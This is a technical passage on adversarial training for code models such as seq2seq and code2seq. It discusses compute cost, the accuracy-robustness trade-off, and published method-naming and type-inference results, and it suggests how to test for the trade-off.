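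### Pretrained models and missing training times

For a CodeBERT-style model, searching over embeddings keeps the computation small and predictable. SPACE makes three passes per batch, so it needs about three times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. By contrast, a single search with 200 queries per program needs about 13 times the computation of all five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues say limited computing resources restricted them to single training runs and two pretrained models. Their default settings needed about 20 gigabytes of GPU memory. *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation* (2025) also perturbs identifier embeddings, and uses CodeT5 as well as CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT.

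Li and colleagues call the procedure of Ramakrishnan and colleagues "too complicated to be practical" and their own much more efficient. The number of passes supports the claim of efficiency, but no timings do. Neither these two papers nor Bielik and Vechev's gives the total time needed to train a model. All three name the GPUs used, but that is not enough to work out the compute. Among newer work, *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* compares attacks by success, queries and measured search time, which includes the time spent producing adversarial examples but not the time spent training on them.

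Dipongkor and colleagues measured a prediction time of 0.167 seconds for Code Llama, which allows a rough estimate for larger models. If the training set has 22,000 programs with eight variants each, scoring them takes about 8 hours per epoch. Filling seven of the eight variants takes another 21 hours per epoch, if a gradient pass takes three times as long as a prediction. Five epochs of searching would then take about six days, in addition to the weight updates. Running a search with 200 queries per program just once would take longer, at eight days or more.

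## What happens to accuracy on ordinary code

Adversarial training may also reduce accuracy on unaltered programs. Results on images gave researchers reason to expect this. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to withstand changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels in every pixel. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 41.9%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.2% to 79.6%. In the 2020 studies of code models, scores on unaltered programs rose for some models and fell for others.

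### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

Tsipras and colleagues prove that the conflict can be unavoidable, using an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. One feature of each input equals the label 95% of the time. Each of many other features equals the label times a small number $\eta$, plus random noise, so alone it predicts the label barely better than chance. But averaging these features cancels most of the noise. With 10,000 of them, $\eta = 0.03$ and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

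An attacker allowed to shift every feature by 0.06 can change an expected average of +0.03 to −0.03, or −0.03 to +0.03. A classifier that uses the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the first feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If the first feature is right with probability $p$, and clean accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, then

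$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data would not raise these limits, because they come from the task itself.

Like the weak features, variable names are useful evidence that an attacker can change. Suppose a model must choose between two types for a variable. The names indicate the correct type 98% of the time, and the structure of the code indicates it 90% of the time. A model that follows the names is 98% accurate on ordinary code, but an attacker who can rename everything can make it wrong every time. A model that follows the structure is 90% accurate with or without the attack, so it is robust to renaming but 8 points less accurate on ordinary code.

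The theorem doesn't apply if the evidence the attacker can't change always gives the correct label. In code classification, for example, a program's behaviour determines its label, and renaming doesn't change that behaviour. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists in principle, although training may not find it. In method naming, behaviour doesn't fully determine the label. One programmer might call a method `getUser` and another might call it `fetchUser`, and a local variable named `fetched` is evidence for the second name.

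### Conflicting results from 2020

The table gives the clean F1 scores from Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method-naming experiments.

| Model and training | java-small | CodeSearchNet Java | CodeSearchNet Python | Py150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, ordinary | 37.8 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 34.3 |
| seq2seq, data augmentation | 38.8 | 32.6 | 29.8 | 33.7 |
| seq2seq, random-word | 40.0 | 38.1 | 36.6 | 41.8 |
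| seq2seq, min-max | 40.7 | 37.8 | 36.2 | 41.8 |
| code2seq, ordinary | 41.4 | 39.2 | 37.4 | 39.7 |
| code2seq, data augmentation | 42.3 | 39.4 | 36.8 | 39.7 |
| code2seq, random-word | 42.3 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 40.0 |
| code2seq, min-max | 43.6 | 40.6 | 37.3 | 40.2 |

Min-max training raises seq2seq's clean score on all four data sets, by 2.9 to 7.5 points. Code2seq's clean score changes much less, by −0.1 to +2.2 points.

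In type inference, Bielik and Vechev found a small loss for every model. These are median accuracies over three training runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2% (0.2) | 87.5% (0.4) | −0.7 |
| DeepTyper | 88.4% (0.2) | 87.1% (0.3) | −1.3 |
| GCN | 82.6% (0.6) | 81.9% (0.5) | −0.7 |
| GNT | 89.3% (0.9) | 88.3% (0.4) | −1.0 |
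| GGNN | 86.7% (0.4) | 86.1% (0.2) | −0.6 |

Only DeepTyper's drop in accuracy is several times the spread between runs. The drops for the GCN and GNT are barely larger than one standard deviation. But all five models lost accuracy, which would happen only about 3% of the time if adversarial training had no effect and each model were equally likely to rise or fall. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the models share their test programs.

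Bielik and Vechev's full method, which adds representation refinement and a chain of models, raised GGNN's accuracy to 87.7%, a point above ordinary training, and also improved its robustness. It lowered GNT's accuracy to 86.6%, 2.7 points below ordinary training. The GGNN result shows that a more robust system can also be more accurate, but it compares a chain of nine models with a single model. An ordinarily trained chain would be a fairer baseline.

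The 2% penalty that Yefet and colleagues report for some of their defences is for outlier detection. Adversarial training lowered code2vec's clean F1 by 5 points, but this was measured only on methods that the original model had named correctly, so it couldn't show a gain. For example, a model might name 60 of 100 methods correctly before retraining, then 57 of those 60 and 5 of the other 40 afterwards. Its total would rise from 60 to 62, but its score on the original 60 would fall from 100% to 95%.

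### What could explain the gains

Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected adversarial training to hurt clean performance, so they kept the clean loss in their objective to limit the damage. Bielik and Vechev trained only on the worst rewrites, so it makes sense that their models lost accuracy. Keeping the clean loss can explain why a score doesn't fall, but not why it rises. Reducing that loss's weight from 100% in ordinary training to 40% is no reason to expect a higher score.

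Training on unmodified examples as well doesn't remove the trade-off for images either. When Tsipras and colleagues filled half of each batch with unmodified images in the CIFAR-10 setting above, clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, still well below the 92.2% of ordinary training, and robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

More varied training data better explains seq2seq's gains. Its average clean F1 rises from 33.3 with ordinary training to 39.1 with either random-word or min-max training, so the gain doesn't depend on searching for harmful words. Processing more programs doesn't explain the gain either, because data augmentation also trains on two versions of each program but adds only 0.4 points. Its gain is probably smaller because it reuses one fixed rewrite of each program, while the other two procedures keep varying theirs.

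Code2seq's smaller gains fit this explanation. It samples new tree paths at every step, so its input already varies, and it trained for 20 epochs instead of 10.

The variety could be more valuable when training data is scarce. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they used few training images. The benefit shrank as they added more images, and eventually the ordinary model was more accurate. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used less than half of each original training set, so their models may have been in the range where adversarial training still helps. They report that the smaller sets hardly affected performance, which counts against this explanation, but they don't give the scores for the full sets. Repeating the experiment with 50,000, 150,000 and 400,000 methods would show whether the gain in clean accuracy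 shrinks as the training set grows.

Adversarial training doesn't always improve accuracy when data is scarce, though. Bielik and Vechev trained on only 1,000 programs, with about 140,000 expressions to label, and all five models lost accuracy. Their attacker could change many names and constants at once, so the harm from training on heavily altered code may have outweighed any benefit from the extra variety.

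Seq2seq may also have improved because it relied less on names. A variable name that predicts the method's name in one project may mislead in another, so relying less on names could help with unfamiliar code. But training on gradient-chosen words penalizes reliance on names more than training on random words does, and it doesn't raise seq2seq's clean score any further. It raises code2seq's by about half a point on average, mostly on java-small. Hiding the names in the test programs would test this explanation more directly. If adversarial training has reduced the reliance on names, the adversarially trained model's F1 should fall less than the ordinary model's.

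Reducing this reliance eventually becomes costly, as code2vec's 9.6-point loss from masking all variable names shows.

### Why a weak baseline can hide the trade-off

The trade-off concerns the best clean accuracy a model can reach at each level of robustness. The ordinary seq2seq model was clearly below its best on Py150, where the same network scored 34.3 after ordinary training and 41.8 after training on rewrites of the same methods. A model this far below its best can improve in both clean and robust performance, even if the two conflict later.

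The theorem allows for this. With $p = 0.95$, a clean accuracy of 90% gives an upper bound of 190% on robust accuracy, so it imposes no restriction. The bound falls below 100% only when clean accuracy exceeds about 94.7%. The corresponding threshold for method naming is hard to estimate because programmers name methods inconsistently, but there is little reason to think a model with an F1 of 34 has reached it.

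Comparing min-max training with random-word training avoids much of this problem, because both use varied rewrites. Choosing words by gradient instead of at random raised F1 under a one-step gradient attack by about 3 points for each architecture, without lowering the average clean score. This is good evidence that some extra robustness can be gained without losing accuracy on ordinary code. However, both methods give much of the weight to rewritten programs, so both may already have lost accuracy relative to a well-trained ordinary model.

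### How to check for a trade-off

A practitioner can look for the trade-off by varying $\lambda$, the weight of the clean loss, and plotting clean against robust performance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues published scores only for $\lambda = 0.4$, so their results don't show how much clean performance each further gain in robustness costs. A sweep might look like this, with invented F1 scores:

| Training | Clean F1 | F1 under attack |
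|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short schedule | 34 | 17 |
| Ordinary, well tuned ($\lambda = 1$) | 42 | 20 |
| $\lambda = 0.8$ | 42 | 29 |
| $\lambda = 0.4$ | 39 | 33 |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 35 | 34 |

Every adversarially trained model is more accurate than the short-schedule model, both on clean code and under attack. Compared with the well-tuned model, $\lambda = 0.8$ adds 9 points under attack without lowering accuracy on clean code. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.4 adds another 4 points under attack but loses 3 on clean code. Lowering it to 0 adds 1 more point under attack and loses another 4 on clean code. Someone who expects frequent attacks might choose 0.4, but 0 would be hard to justify.

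The ordinary baseline should get the same training programs, at least as many weight updates and equally careful tuning. It should train until its validation score stops improving, because a fixed number of epochs may favour the procedure that learns more per epoch. A second baseline should use random words with the same $\lambda$ and sketches. If it matches min-max training's gain on clean code, the gain came from the rewrites and not from the search for harmful words. The attack used for the plot should be stronger than the one used in training, because a weak search could make the curve look better than it is.

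Measuring a difference of a point or less in clean score takes several training runs. If the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging three runs of each procedure reduces this to about 0.4. By this standard, most of code2seq's changes in clean score are too small to interpret from single runs.

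The sweep needs 12 training runs, three for each of four values of $\lambda$ below 1. By the earlier estimate for seq2seq, these would take about as much compute as 140 ordinary runs if they used min-max training, or 56 if they used random words. Since the two procedures gave seq2seq almost the same clean scores at $\lambda = 0.4$, one way to save compute is to measure clean scores with random words first, then run min-max training only for the most promising values of $\lambda$.

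Average scores can still hide a loss of accuracy on programs where the answer depends on the names, such as a function in which only the name `radix` indicates that a parameter is a number. One can find these programs by running an ordinary model with and without the names and selecting those it gets right only with them. That model shouldn't also serve as the baseline, because it would score 100% on the selected programs by construction. A second ordinary model, trained with a different random seed, can serve as the baseline instead.

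If the programs where names matter most make up 20% of the test set, a 10-point loss on them and a 3-point gain on the rest would raise the overall score by 0.4 points. A reader who saw only the overall score could conclude that adversarial training had not reduced accuracy, even though the model had become much worse on those programs.
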